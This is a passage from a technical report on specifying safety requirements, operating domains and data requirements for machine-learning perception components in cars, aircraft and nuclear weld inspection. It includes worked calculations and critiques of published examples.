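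The length of a gap in detection can matter more than how often gaps occur. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of one car following another, in which gap length affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the software loses track of the stopped car after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more misses lead to a crash.

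A safety case therefore needs to state how errors in single frames relate to dangerous events. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that uses single-frame error rates to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula may differ between driving conditions. Gauerhof and colleagues take the simpler approach of limiting misses within a sequence. Their detector should miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 frames, but they could not test their model against this limit.

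Pai gives the fullest calculation, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6. A failure therefore takes at least 7 misses. If each image has an independent probability *p* of a miss, the probability of failure is

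P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result meets the limit exactly at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires *p* ≤ 0.1, which corresponds to a recall of at least 0.9 and gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but argues that this does not invalidate the requirements, because the calculation only sets them and testers must then verify the component on real, correlated image sequences. This defence works if the testers check the limit for whole signs. A model that met only the limit for single images could miss one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. But to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for signs is below the limit of 2 in 10,000, the testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs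 without a failure.

### A worked chain for lane centring

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, try to make every step from hazard to model visible. Their example is a function that steers a car along the middle of a motorway lane, using a model that finds the lane markings in camera images. They start with a conventional requirement that the detector must report the lane's position to the tracking software whenever the markings can be seen. This requirement is clear but sets no limit on errors, so they use a template with fields for the context, the metric, its limit, the number of frames over which it applies, the probability of failure and the confidence.

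The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the speed is 31 metres per second, about 70 mph. A perfectly centred car thus has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. The main requirements run as follows:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car leaves the safe drivable area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position exceeds 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
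| Perception | The software extrapolates from earlier lane markings for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Classification accuracy is at least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall is above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Model | The mean squared position error of correct detections is below "0.66 m" |

The perception requirements improve on SR1 because they limit how long an error may last. In the study, 0.94 seconds corresponds to 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second. The 143 frames then last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels about 44 metres in that time.

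The figures for the model are less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, and represent this with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame. They require the probability of errors throughout 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and conclude that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889, which permits errors in 11.1% of frames. They cite other safeguards in the system and the results of offline tests, but give no calculation. The limits on recall and precision are still based on the original 2.7%.

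The 2.7% is also doubtful. The study leaves its full derivations to later work, but the figure can be reproduced by multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the one before, and setting the product equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If that is the method, the probabilities exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards, which is impossible. Capping them at 1 would permit errors in about 24% of frames, so the published limit is on the strict side. However, it depends heavily on the formula and on a growth factor for which the study gives no evidence.

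The last requirement has a units error, because mean squared error is measured in square metres, not metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the root mean square error could be as high as 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows. A limit of 0.44 square metres would match that requirement, but it would restrict only the average, so a few large errors could still occur among many small ones.

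These faults justify correcting the numbers but not abandoning the approach. Shahbeigi and colleagues give a justification for each link in the chain, so a reader can find the weak ones. A bare requirement for a mean average precision of 0.90 would give an assessor much less to check.

They also treat robustness differently from AMLAS. They attach the performance requirements to small parts of the operating domain, such as a motorway in sunshine, instead of writing separate robustness requirements. They then add further parts, such as rain, until they have covered every condition that affects the model. Pai suggests a third approach, a single limit on the failure rate that covers both unusual and normal inputs. Any of these could work, as long as the requirements specify which conditions count and whether the model has to pass in each.

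### Choosing the operating point

Once developers have trained a detector, they still have to choose its confidence threshold. The resulting combination of misses and false alarms is called the operating point. Invented figures for one stop-sign detector show how the requirements narrow the choice:

| Threshold | Misses, as a share of frames with a sign | False detections, as a share of frames without one |
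|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.3% |

Only the middle threshold satisfies both SR1 and SR2. The model has the same average precision in all three rows, so that metric can't be used to choose between the thresholds. A weaker model might have no acceptable threshold, and the developers would then have to improve it or shift more of the work to the rest of the system.

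Requirements should limit both missed and false detections, because a detector could avoid every miss by reporting a stop sign in every frame. Some published examples cover only missed detections. Gauerhof and colleagues leave unnecessary stops out of their study, and Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to add false detections later.

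Whether a missed detection or a false positive is more dangerous depends on the application. For a stop sign, a miss is probably worse. *Synthetica* (2024), a paper on robot perception, associates safety with fewer false positives and suggests a weighted score that favours precision over recall. For the weld-reading tool, the balance depends partly on whether a radiographer checks the marks first.

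Errors of the same kind can also differ in how dangerous they are. A car must detect a pedestrian crossing in front of it but can safely miss a vehicle 50 metres behind that is driving away. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) therefore weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course and the time left before a collision. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the urgency of each object by the likely severity of a crash, then give the worst case 16 times the weight of an ordinary one. On a dataset of simulated or recorded accidents, such a score can reveal dangerous misses that precision and recall do not show.

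These scores are better than unweighted averages for finding a model's worst errors. They are less suitable as acceptance limits, because designers choose the weights and a score of 0.9 does not correspond to a particular accident rate. A safety case would still need limits on the dangerous events themselves.

### When nobody can write the full specification

A list of requirements may be precise about the wrong things if, as Adelard argues, people use AI for tasks that nobody can specify completely. Safety researchers call the difference between what people expect of a system and what its written requirements contain the "semantic gap".

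*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, gives the example requirement "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light." This omits cases such as a broken signal or a police officer waving the car through. The IET describes a safety specification as a set of proxies for what people intend. Conventional software has the same problem, but the missing case may be harder to identify afterwards with a trained model.

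One reply is to specify only part of the behaviour, and to choose a part that is sufficient for safety. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts" for this. For each true state of the system, such as a car's real position in its lane, a contract gives a set of readings that the model may return. It has to meet two conditions:

- In a stated range of environments, the model's actual reading always falls within the set.
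- The controller keeps the system safe whichever reading in the set it receives.

For example, when a car is 0.3 metres left of centre, the contract might accept any reading between 0.1 and 0.5 metres, so nobody has to define what a lane marking looks like. Engineers can prove the second condition mathematically, which shows that the car stays in its lane as long as the first condition holds. The first condition is still a claim about a trained model, and it applies only in the stated environments. Contracts also work better for measurable quantities such as position than for categories such as "pedestrian". For categories, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes building a widely accepted benchmark of what the concept includes, which developers could use to find gaps in their data and models.

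Safety requirements can also use human performance as the standard. Paterson and colleagues use the careful and competent driver, and Pai cites research that requires a vision model to cope with any change to an image that doesn't affect human performance. A human baseline is a defensible way to set the required performance, but someone has to measure it, which is difficult for rare errors. A model may also match the human error rate while failing on cases that any person would get right, and other road users won't expect those failures.

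The third reply is to check the requirements before relying on them. Paterson and colleagues describe two common methods. Domain experts can review whether the ML requirements would deliver the system safety requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that just meets the ML requirements and see what happens. Simulation is the better test of the numbers, because experts can't easily judge whether detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames is enough. Engineers could inject misses in 5% of frames, first at random and then in long runs, and count the signs that the car drives past. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simulator similarly for an automated braking system, and treats each failure as a mismatch between what stakeholders expect, what the designers assumed about the world and what the system does. However, a simulator contains only the situations that somebody programmed, so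 it is less good at exposing missing cases, which experts may notice.

Together these replies narrow the semantic gap, but none of them closes it. The IET advises against developing the specification of the user's need from whatever data are available, which may be a tempting way to avoid the problem, especially where data are scarce and expensive. It wants engineers to start from the hazards and possible accidents, then use the requirements to decide which data to collect. But it allows the choice of technology to influence the more detailed requirements, because a trained model can fail in ways that a conventional system would not.

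The archive for ONR's weld application contains only defects. A team that wrote its requirements from that archive would probably specify how well the model must find and classify defects, but might never mention sound welds. A model that marked every weld as defective could then meet every requirement.

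## Operating domain

A requirement such as "find 90% of the defects" holds only under certain conditions, which the operating domain specifies. For the weld-reading tool, it might cover pipes of one type of steel, within a range of thicknesses, X-rayed with one type of machine. Developers use the operating domain to decide what data to collect, testers to decide what to test, and operators to decide when to stop relying on the component.

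### Three meanings of the term

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, distinguishes two terms in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The "operational domain" (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work as intended. The "operational design domain" (ODD) is a more detailed version for the part that contains the trained model. EASA wants both because the operating conditions that aviation engineers already record for a system are not formal or detailed enough to guide the choice of training data.

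Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA would call the OD. "ODD" therefore means different things in a car maker's safety case and an aircraft maker's.

The 2023 nuclear list, reprinted in the magazine Operations Engineer, gives a third meaning, equating the AI component's operating domain with "the whole system". On this reading, the domain includes the equipment around the model. Accordingly, ONR and the Environment Agency include ageing motors, along with changes in lighting or temperature, among the changes in an AI's operating environment that could alter its performance.

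For the weld tool, the three meanings might look like this:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions of the whole system (EASA's OD) | New stainless-steel pipe welds, inspected indoors at one site |
| Conditions of the trained model (EASA's ODD) | Images with a stated resolution, contrast and noise level, showing walls 5 to 20 mm thick |
| The system around the component (the 2023 list) | The X-ray machine, the scanner, the viewing software and the radiographers |

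A safety case needs all three and should make clear which one each statement describes. The model's domain is always more detailed than the system's but not always narrower. Werner and colleagues start the model's domain as a subset of the system's conditions but accept that it may grow beyond them, because training on a wider range of data can make a model more accurate and stable.

### Four kinds of input

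The IET divides the inputs that a model might receive into four "domain spaces":

- The input domain is everything the software can accept. For a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has about 2.4 million digits, and almost all of them look like random noise.
- The operational domain is what the model may receive in its intended use, including the effects of the environment.
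- The failure domain is what it may receive when something else in the system has failed, such as an image from a faulty X-ray tube.
- The adversarial domain is what it may receive from an attacker. The IET gives the example of a road sign with stickers on it.

A description of normal conditions covers only the operational domain, so failures are easy to forget. The 2023 sandbox participants thought it would be hard to train an AI system to recognise that its camera or lighting had failed, and preferred protection that does not use AI. The domain statement should therefore list the failures the model must handle and those other equipment must catch.

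### Counting the combinations

Paterson and colleagues describe the conditions for their stop-sign detector with six features:

- rain: none, low, medium or high
- fog: none, low, medium or high
- angle of glare: none, 0, 30 or 60 degrees
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark
- how much of the sign something hides: none, 10% or 50%
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Their robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector reaches its minimum score "over the features and ranges of variability". Testers could interpret this as requiring only 16 settings, starting from a clear day and an undamaged sign and changing one feature at a time, or as requiring all 1,728 combinations, each with enough images to measure performance. Changing one feature at a time could miss dangerous interactions, because a detector may work in fog and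 on a half-hidden sign but fail when the two occur together.

Some combinations, such as strong glare in dense fog, may be so rare that developers can justify leaving them out. Other conditions need more precise definitions. "Medium" rain has no measurable definition, so two testers could disagree about whether a video qualifies. The levels for hidden signs don't specify whether the detector must work when 30% or 70% of the sign is hidden.

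The list also has no entry for snow, and adding one with four levels would raise the total to 6,912. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of features, but acknowledge that it is still a research question how to assure that an ODD is complete.

### Writing a domain down

Werner and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adapt a table format from ISO 34503, a standard for automated cars. Each row contains an attribute, its permitted values, a unit and a label that marks the row as included or excluded. The rows fall into three groups: fixed surroundings, environmental conditions such as weather and radio links, and moving objects, including the system itself. The labels have exact meanings:

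- Included: the system should work under this condition, in any combination with the other included conditions.
- Excluded: nobody may operate the system under this condition, or someone or something must deactivate it.
- Not listed: the developers assume that the condition has no effect, and have to validate that assumption.

The DLR format for the model's own domain adds a column for the sensor that supplies each value and another for the distribution (how often each value occurs). Adelard also calls for the description of the operating environment to include the distribution of inputs, because a model tends to perform best on the kinds of input that were common in its training data.

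Ranges alone are not enough, because overall performance also depends on the mix of cases within them. Suppose the weld tool finds 95% of defects in thin pipes and 80% in thick ones. If 90% of the defects are in thin pipes, it finds 93.5% overall. If the plant moves on to a job where only 30% are in thin pipes, it finds 84.5%, which is below the 90% target even though every pipe is still within the permitted range.

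The table also needs to show what happens when conditions leave the domain. Adelard says that any monitor needs a recovery strategy, and expects this usually to be a handover to a person, because a conventional system that could do the same job is unlikely to exist. For the weld tool used as a second reader, part of the table might be:

| Condition | Permitted | How the plant checks it | What happens otherwise |
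|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Stainless steel | Weld record | The software rejects the image |
| Wall thickness | 5–20 mm, with 90% of defects in walls under 12 mm | Weld record, with a monthly count | The software rejects the image; if the mix changes, the plant retests the tool |
| X-ray machine | One named model, serviced in the past year | Equipment log | The radiographer reads alone |
| Image contrast | Within set limits | Software measures a test piece that appears in every image | The radiographer repeats the exposure |

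Werner and colleagues note that their format cannot express conditions that depend on each other or conditions that change over time. For example, a 20 mm wall might be acceptable only with a longer exposure, but separate rows for thickness and exposure would permit every combination of the two. They leave both limitations to future versions of the format. They also suggest that developers could translate a table into a formal specification language so that software can check it for contradictions. People without specialist training could still read the table, but the translation would add complexity.

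### From a concept of operations to a model's domain

The DLR team tried its method on PYCASX, a program that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and recommends a manoeuvre. PYCASX takes its inspiration from ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in precalculated tables. These tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One AI component advises on climbing or descending and the other on turning. The team derived a domain for each in four steps:

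1. They wrote a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some outside the system's intended conditions. PYCASX is a last resort for pilots in one class of European airspace. It gets its own aircraft's position from GPS, and other aircraft's positions from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast where they are. The pilot decides whether the recommended manoeuvre is safe before carrying it out.
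2. They turned this into a domain for the whole system, with altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, speeds up to 600 knots, and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute.
3. They divided the system into functions and found that only those that choose the advice use AI.
4. They went through the system's conditions, kept those that matter to each AI component and converted them into the form that it receives.

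The fourth step changes the domain's numerical limits. The vertical component uses the difference in altitude between two aircraft instead of the altitude of either. Its domain covers differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction, because its look-ahead time is up to 60 seconds and two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each would close a 10,000-foot gap in that time. The horizontal component has a maximum distance of 122,000 feet, which is about the gap that two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each would close in a minute.

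Werner and colleagues compare their horizontal domain, which has 18 rows, with one that the MLEAP research consortium wrote for a similar system. The MLEAP version consists of six numerical ranges and does not specify the type of aircraft, so a developer who followed it could include helicopters in the training data. The 18-row version permits only aeroplanes.

The longer table still has faults. The concept of operations restricts PYCASX to European airspace, but the system's domain allows every latitude and longitude. Both AI components' domains set the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier research did, and assume no GPS error. Taken literally, the zero reaction time excludes every flight with a human pilot. If a pilot took five seconds to react, two aircraft closing at the maximum vertical rate would lose 833 feet of separation before the manoeuvre began.

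The distribution column is also blank except where a value is constant. Werner and colleagues say that developers can fill it in only after collecting the data. But they also want the operating domain to guide data collection, and a distribution copied from a dataset can't show that the dataset is representative. Developers therefore need at least an estimate from another source, such as air traffic records.

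### The status of EASA's rules

EASA's 2024 concept paper gives developers an early indication of what the regulator is likely to expect, but it isn't binding. The formal process began on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) reported that the consultation would close in February 2026.

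NPA 2025-07 sets out a generic framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations for individual areas of aviation. EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and asked for comments by 12 August 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presented its approach through NPA 2025-07 and "Proposed Issue 03".

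Developers can already use the OD and ODD to organise their work, but the definitions will probably change. Werner and colleagues found some of them ambiguous. For example, they could not tell whether developers may derive an ODD from data they have already collected, or only from the system's requirements. They chose the second interpretation, which is safer because a domain derived from existing data would leave out any conditions missing from the data.

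### A listed condition that no sensor can detect

The PYCASX domain excludes adverse weather, so someone or something should deactivate the system in bad weather. However, its only sensors are GPS and ADS-B, and it has no way to measure the weather. The domains of the two AI components specify no environmental conditions, so the exclusion is missing at the level where engineers choose the data.

The condition on other aircraft is harder to enforce. The domain includes only aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B, and PYCASX has no other way to detect them. If another aircraft's transmitter fails, the encounter is outside the domain, but the system has no means of detecting this.

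Developers can deal with such a condition by adding a sensor or by assigning the check to a person, who then needs a definition of "adverse" clear enough to apply. They can also test the system under the excluded condition and add that condition to the domain if the results are good. This may be the best option for weather, because PYCASX works from positions and speeds rather than images. Bad weather might still reduce how quickly an aircraft can climb, but the domain already sets a minimum for that. Switching the system off in bad weather would also remove a last-resort warning when pilots are less able to see each other.

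Adelard describes a similar problem with cameras. Developers may design an object detector for certain lighting conditions, but software may be unable to tell from an image whether those conditions are met. Adelard suggests narrowing the domain to one the system can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by installing lamps and monitoring the light level. A light meter is much easier to justify in a safety case than a second AI model that judges the lighting.

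### An unlisted condition that matters

Under the DLR rule, leaving snow out of the stop-sign table means assuming that snow doesn't affect the detector. That is unlikely to be true, even if the row for hidden signs covers some of snow's effects. The opposite rule, that anything unlisted is excluded, would avoid this mistake but make the system unusable. No table can list everything that might appear in a street, so the car would always be outside its domain.

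Developers therefore have to search for missing conditions. Werner and colleagues recommend dividing the environment into layers and examining each one, then consulting standards, experts and existing datasets. They also suggest tracing the signal's path to the sensor and noting everything along it. For the weld tool, the X-rays pass through the pipe and whatever is inside it before reaching the detector. Water left in the pipe would absorb some of the X-rays, but the weld table above has no row for water.

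None of these methods can prove that a list is complete, so it helps to record the conditions the team considered and dismissed, with the reason for each. An assessor can then challenge a reason, such as "the plant always drains pipes before inspection", and ask for evidence. Without this record, an assessor can't tell whether the team judged a condition harmless or never thought of it.

### Staying inside the domain

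Adelard distinguishes three regions of operating conditions:

- The safe region contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. Engineers derive it from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis.
- The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI works well.
- The operational envelope contains the conditions that the operator expects in normal use.

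The operational envelope should lie inside both the safe region and the effective region. A robot arm that moves accurately, but at a speed that could break its glovebox, is effective but not safe. A weld tool may perform badly on very thick pipes without creating an immediate danger, if a radiographer reads every film properly. Adelard warns that the boundary of the effective region is rarely clear, and that a model may still fail on isolated inputs inside the region.

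Three kinds of monitor can help keep a system within these limits. An environment monitor checks the inputs and surroundings. A health monitor checks signals inside the AI component, such as its confidence in an answer. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits. Adelard expects any AI system to include measures to keep its inputs within the domain, but concludes that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" to detect out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data).

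A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs has to learn from the training data what a familiar input looks like, so any gaps in the data affect the monitor as well as the model. The available methods also assume that the training data have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, which is often in doubt. Some of these methods make the model less accurate. Confidence scores don't solve the problem because, according to Adelard, they are approximations that shouldn't be treated as probabilities.

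False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 weld images are unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the ordinary ones. It raises 585 alarms, of which 90 are genuine, and misses 10 unfamiliar images. Radiographers who find that about 85% of the alarms are false may start to ignore them.

Simple checks on measurable conditions are more dependable. Software that compares the wall thickness in the weld record with the permitted range will reject every pipe that is too thick, provided the record is correct. Adelard's other examples include limiting a robot's range of movement and using satellite positioning to keep a vehicle within a set area. For unfamiliar inputs that such checks can't catch, Adelard recommends making the model more robust and thoroughly examining the consequences of failure in the hazard analysis. Analysts should assume that some of these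 inputs will reach the model unnoticed.

### Moving to a new setting

In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency recommended that anyone transferring an AI system to a new operation or phase should assume that its existing training data are no longer adequate, because those data would be incomplete but would still strongly influence the system's output. They also suggested that some tests normally done at the factory may have to be done on site, because the surroundings can affect performance.

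The strictness of the 2023 presumption can be useful even when the new setting closely resembles the old one. Suppose a plant trains the weld tool during construction and wants to use it on the same welds ten years later. The steel, the wall thickness and the X-ray machine are the same, so every row of the domain table still matches. But the tool was trained on manufacturing defects such as pores, and the plant is now looking for cracks that developed in service. Background radiation may also fog the images. Under the presumption, the operator would have to look for such differences, which a comparison of the two tables would miss.

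In 2026, ONR took a more flexible view of related questions. It advised developers to consider from the outset whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be appropriate, because good manufacturing leaves few defects to learn from. It also said that not every change to a system or its data requires complete revalidation, and recommended a proportionate assessment of whether a change affects, for example, the inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it.

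The two positions are compatible, since the first puts the burden of proof on the operator and the second suggests how the operator could meet it. But ONR's 2026 comments concern the initial choice of data and changes during operation, so applying them to a move between settings goes beyond what ONR said.

The operating domain can also change while the system stays in the same place. The IET mentions seasonal changes and degrading sensors, and recommends monitoring the data in operation to detect unanticipated drift. According to Adelard, a model trained on a narrow range of conditions may be more accurate at first, but one trained on a wider range may cope better when conditions change.

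For a planned transfer, an operator could compare the two domains row by row, compare how often each condition occurs, and then test the model on examples from the new setting. To meet the plant's detection standard again, the weld tool would have to find 29 of 29 defects from the new setting, or at least 45 of 46. A well-run plant may not have that many defects, and until it does, the operator could keep the tool as a second reader. If the tool fails the test, its developers would have to retrain it with data from the new setting, or the operator would have to exclude that setting from the domain.

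## Data definitions and data requirements

The operating domain determines which conditions the data have to cover. Developers also need to state what the data mean and how good they must be. A data definition gives the meaning, form and source of each input, output and label. A data requirement is a condition that a dataset can pass or fail, such as a minimum number of images of thick pipes. The 2023 nuclear list includes only the data definition, which isn't enough to judge whether a dataset is good enough to train or test a model.

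### Defining the data

Omitting the unit from a label's definition can make a system dangerous even when the model makes no mistakes. Speed-limit signs in both Germany and Britain show a number in a red circle, but "30" means 30 km/h in Germany and 30 mph (48 km/h) in Britain. Suppose a developer trains a sign reader on German images with the label "speed limit 30", and the car's software interprets the output as km/h. The model could read every British sign correctly and the car would still drive much too slowly. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because each label matches the number on its sign. The fault is that the definition doesn't specify whether the label means a printed number or a speed.

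*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, separates the two kinds of statement in a similar way. It defines a data artefact as an item or collection of data, a data property as a characteristic an artefact can have, and a data safety requirement as a requirement to achieve, maintain or demonstrate a property for an artefact. It lists 24 properties, including format, resolution and timeliness, and notes that a hazard typically arises when one of them is lost. A team can therefore take each artefact in turn and ask what would happen if it lost each property. For example, if the wall thickness in a weld record is wrong, the software may accept an image of a pipe outside the operating domain.

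For the weld-reading tool, part of the data statement might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Greyscale radiograph from one named detector, 0.1 mm per pixel | No image has more than 10 dead pixels |
| Wall thickness | Nominal thickness in mm, from the weld record | At least 50 defects are in walls over 12 mm |
| Defect length | Longest straight line across the defect, in mm | Two readers agree to within 0.5 mm on 95% of defects |
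| Label "needs repair" | Two radiographers judge separately that the defect exceeds the plant's limit, and a third settles disagreements | A check of 300 random labels finds no errors |
| Label "sound" | The same readers find no defect above the limit | At least 1,000 images have this label |

Labels are the hardest data fields to define. For a weld, "needs repair" could mean that a radiographer judged repair necessary, that the plant repaired the weld, or that a laboratory cut it open and found a defect. A model trained on repair records learns to reproduce past decisions, including mistaken ones.

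### The stop-sign data requirements

Paterson and colleagues ask developers to write requirements for four properties of the data:

- Relevance is how well the data represent the operating environment and the system that will use the model.
- Completeness is how well the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirements, for every class of object.
- Accuracy is whether variations in collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within limits that the safety requirements can tolerate.
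- Balance is whether each class has enough samples.

Other documents define these words differently. In the SCSC guidance, data are complete if nothing is missing or lost. A set of sign images with every file intact but none taken in fog would be complete by that definition but incomplete in the AMLAS sense, so a safety case should define the terms it uses.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the same stop-sign example under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The data are about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign, taken on German roads for a car that will drive in Britain. The five requirements, and what the developers in the example do about each, are:

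| Requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance): images sufficiently represent those from the car's own camera | Accept a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2 (relevance): all signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use |
| DR3 (accuracy): each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check a random sample |
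| DR4 (balance): equal numbers of each British road sign | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 (completeness): samples of each viable combination of conditions | Add synthetic images, because heavy rain is too rare in the data |

The example shows how to check data against written requirements, and most of the fixes are sensible, though several are less effective than they appear. Removing German signs satisfies DR2 as written, but it doesn't add the British signs missing from the German data. The remaining signs are also mostly on the right-hand side of the road, whereas British signs are mostly on the left. DR1 should rule out these mismatches, but its word "sufficiently" is too vague to test. The developers could collect a small set of British images and require the model's recall on them to be within, say, two percentage points of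 its recall on the German ones.

DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a box around the entire image would pass. Even a small labelling error can cause a large error in estimated distance. Suppose a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide and the camera has a 60-degree field of view across 1,920 pixels. At 80 metres the sign is about 16 pixels wide. If the car estimates distance from width, a box one pixel too wide changes the estimate by about 5 metres, four times the error that SR3 allows. Training would not make labellers that precise, so testers would need the sign's true position from another source, such as a survey.

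Merging the wildlife warnings changes the data definition as well as the balance. The merge is harmless if the car should react the same way to a deer sign and a wild-horse sign, and the safety case should explain why the same reaction is right. Strictly, DR4 is still unmet, because the data contains unequal numbers of the individual signs.

None of the five requirements mentions images without a stop sign, although SR2 limits false detections and Paterson and colleagues note that a model may mistake a tree or an advertising board for a sign. A sixth requirement could set a minimum number of images without a stop sign. The archive for ONR's weld application has a similar gap because it contains no sound welds.

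### Equal numbers or real frequencies

DR4 conflicts with the aim of representing real roads. Speed-limit signs are far more common than wild-horse warnings, so a dataset with equal numbers of each can't also match what the camera will see. Developers can resolve the conflict by stating which claim each mix of data supports:

| Mix of data | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each sign | The model had enough examples to learn every sign, including rare ones |
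| Real frequencies | The car will make a certain number of misses and false detections per 1,000 miles |
| Extra difficult cases | The model still works in the worst conditions in the domain |

The choice affects the model's answers as well as its test scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sign given an image is proportional to how well the image fits the sign multiplied by how common the sign is:

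P(sign | image) ∝ P(image | sign) × P(sign)

A model trained on equal numbers of each sign in effect calculates probabilities as if all signs were equally common. If a blurred image fits a wild-horse warning twice as well as a speed limit, the model gives the warning a probability of 2/3. But if speed limits are 50 times as common on the road, the true probability is 2/52, or about 4%, so the model will usually be wrong about such images.

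Developers can adjust the model's scores to account for the real frequencies, or leave the bias in place for a sign such as "stop", where a miss is worse than a false alarm. Either choice is defensible if they record it. Paterson and colleagues advise more generally that each class needs enough samples to meet the safety requirements, which avoids the conflict better than DR4 does. They acknowledge that the samples that matter most for safety are often the hardest to obtain.

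### How many images completeness takes

The six features in the stop-sign operating domain give 1,728 combinations. DR5 requires samples of each viable combination but doesn't specify how many. With 100 images of each, the developers would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone, and about 7.4 million for all 43 classes. Even 100 images would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate for each combination. If a model detects 95 of the 100 signs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

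The German dataset averages about 1,200 images per class, fewer than the number of combinations. Even if no two images shared the same conditions, a class of average size would have no image for at least 500 combinations. DR5 could hold for every class only if the developers ruled out roughly 30% of the combinations as not viable, or created many synthetic images.

Software testers often reduce such numbers with pairwise coverage, in which every value of each feature appears at least once with every value of each other feature. Heavy rain must appear with dense fog, with darkness and with a half-hidden sign, but not necessarily with all three together. The six features have 183 such pairs of values. Rain and fog have four levels each, which makes 16 pairs, and each image can show only one of them. Pairwise coverage therefore needs at least 16 combinations, or 1,600 images per sign at 100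 images per combination. That is less than 1% of 172,800, although a real plan may need a few more combinations.

The smaller set of combinations misses many interactions among three or more features. The six features have 847 possible triples of values, and each combination contains 20 of them, so 16 combinations can include at most 320, leaving at least 62% untested. The untested triples could easily include a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, which Paterson and colleagues give as an example of a case that is particularly hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems.

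Pairwise testing also assumes that one or two settings are enough to trigger most faults, an expectation from conventional software that may not hold for a trained model. A reasonable plan would use pairwise coverage as a minimum, then add the three-way combinations that experts consider dangerous and the combinations that occur most often on the road. The safety case should then claim coverage of pairs, not of the whole domain.

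### Wrong labels

Even widely used datasets contain many wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, then paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The test sets cover everyday objects and texts, so these rates don't carry over directly to radiographs, which take more skill to label but are usually labelled by people with more training.

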